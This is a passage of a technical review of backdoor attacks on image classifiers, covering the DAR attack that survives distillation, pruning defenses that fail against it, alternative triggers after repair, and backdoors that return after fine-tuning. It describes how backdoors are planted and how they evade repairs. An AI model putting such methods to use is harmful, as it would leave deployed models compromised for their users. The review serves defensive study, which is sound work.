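Distillation removes a backdoor because the clean images don't contain the trigger. Lee and colleagues designed an attack, DAR, in which some clean images do contain it, because the trigger is a visual pattern that a small share of ordinary images already have. The adversary controls the teacher's training and changes only the labels of those images. Later, they apply the same pattern to any picture they want the model to misclassify.

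When someone distils a backdoored teacher into a student on clean data, a few of the images contain the trigger pattern, and the teacher's outputs for them favour the target class. The student therefore learns to connect the pattern with the target. Lee and colleagues call such backdoors support-persistent because the clean data support this connection.

The ImageNet tests used two kinds of pattern: a small region in the corner of the picture, and the picture's coarse structure of light and colour (its low-frequency waves).

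| Teacher and student | Pattern | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR | Student's clean accuracy | Accuracy with an honest teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | Corner | 99.95% | 96.23% | 68.52% | 70.50% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | Coarse structure | 100% | 96.65% | 70.08% | 70.50% |
| ResNet-18 to half-width ResNet-18 | Corner | 99.93% | 94.83% | 59.43% | 61.89% |
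| ResNet-18 to half-width ResNet-18 | Coarse structure | 100% | 98.96% | 60.61% | 61.89% |

The paper's claim that the ASR stays above 96% is slightly too strong, because one of the four figures is 94.83%. The backdoor also passed to student models with other architectures. When the student was a small vision transformer, the ASR was 88.42% for the corner pattern and 96.19% for coarse structure.

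The attack's success depends on the data the user chooses for distillation. Lee and colleagues distilled teachers on images from 50 ImageNet classes. When these included the target class, the ASR was 94.68% for the corner pattern and 99.96% for coarse structure. When they left the target class out, the ASR fell to zero. They attribute this to the loss of images that support the backdoor. A simpler possible explanation is that a student trained without images of the target class may rarely predict that class for any image.

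They also looked at which channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same feature) contribute most to the target's score on triggered images. For ordinary triggers, these channels ranked at about the 20th percentile or lower in their contribution on clean images. For DAR, they ranked between the 28th and the 79th. This helps to explain why fine-pruning, which switches off only the channels that are hardly used on clean images, has trouble with DAR. After fine-pruning, the ASR on ResNet-50 was 43.6% for the corner pattern and 100% for coarse structure.

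Another pruning method, CLP, removes channels whose weights make them unusually sensitive. It eliminated the corner-pattern backdoor but left the coarse-structure backdoor with a 99.9% attack success rate. The corner-pattern network's clean accuracy rose from 73.12% to 78.4% after pruning, an oddly large gain for a method that only removes channels, without further training.

The experiments all used digital changes to the image, and those on distillation used teachers trained as ordinary classifiers. It isn't clear how well a support-persistent backdoor would pass from a large self-supervised encoder to smaller encoders distilled from it. This matters because publishers often produce small encoders this way, as Meta did with DINOv3.

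### Other triggers after a repair

Researchers usually judge a repair by checking whether the original trigger still works. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* argues that this check can miss a backdoor, because other pixel changes (alternative triggers) may still move an image's features into the backdoor region. In the experiments, the researchers repaired backdoored networks until the original trigger failed, then searched for alternative triggers.

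The search computes a new faint change for each picture and needs access to the model's weights. It looks for the change that maximises

−ℓ(t, f(x)) + β·(z·r)

The first part is high when the model gives image x the target label t, and the second is high when the features z have moved along r, the average direction in which the original trigger moves features. The constant β balances the two. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after two repairs: BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD with a clean teacher.

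| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch (BadNets) | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

With ten classes, most of the original triggers worked no better than a useless one after repair, but the alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 87% of images. In another test, the researchers assumed that the defender had found the original trigger and fine-tuned the network on triggered images with correct labels. This stopped the original trigger in most cases, but many alternatives still worked.

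The paper concludes that these repairs leave the backdoor region intact, but ordinary adversarial examples, which also fool clean classifiers, could explain much of the result. Before any repair, an adversarial search for the target class without the second part of the formula already succeeded on 98.18% of pictures for the network with the BadNets patch. The researchers found that the original triggers had no effect on clean models, but they do not report how often the search succeeds on a clean model.

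The second part of the formula makes the search follow the trigger's direction, but that direction may also contain ordinary features of the target class, as it seems to in some of the transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied. If it does, moving along it would also help fool a clean model.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored networks on the alternative triggers with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, these triggers still had an ASR above 95% after this fine-tuning for three of the four backdoors in ResNet-18. The researchers attribute this to the breadth of the backdoor region. But each alternative trigger is specific to one picture, so learning the correct labels for some pictures may teach the network little about the others.

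Running the same search on models that never had a backdoor would help distinguish between these explanations. If the search needed much larger changes to reach the target class in those models than in a repaired one, the repair probably did not remove the whole backdoor.

Poison-then-Hide provides the clearest evidence against relying on the original trigger's ASR, because its result doesn't depend on finding new triggers. After repair with MIMIC, the original trigger's ASR was below 4%, which would count as a successful repair in most papers. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images then raised it to as much as 47%. A low ASR straight after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, especially if the user plans to train the model further.

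The traffic-sign firm can't measure this ASR because it doesn't know the trigger. It can check only how a repair changes clean accuracy, so it has to choose a repair based on published results against attacks that may differ from the attack on its own model.
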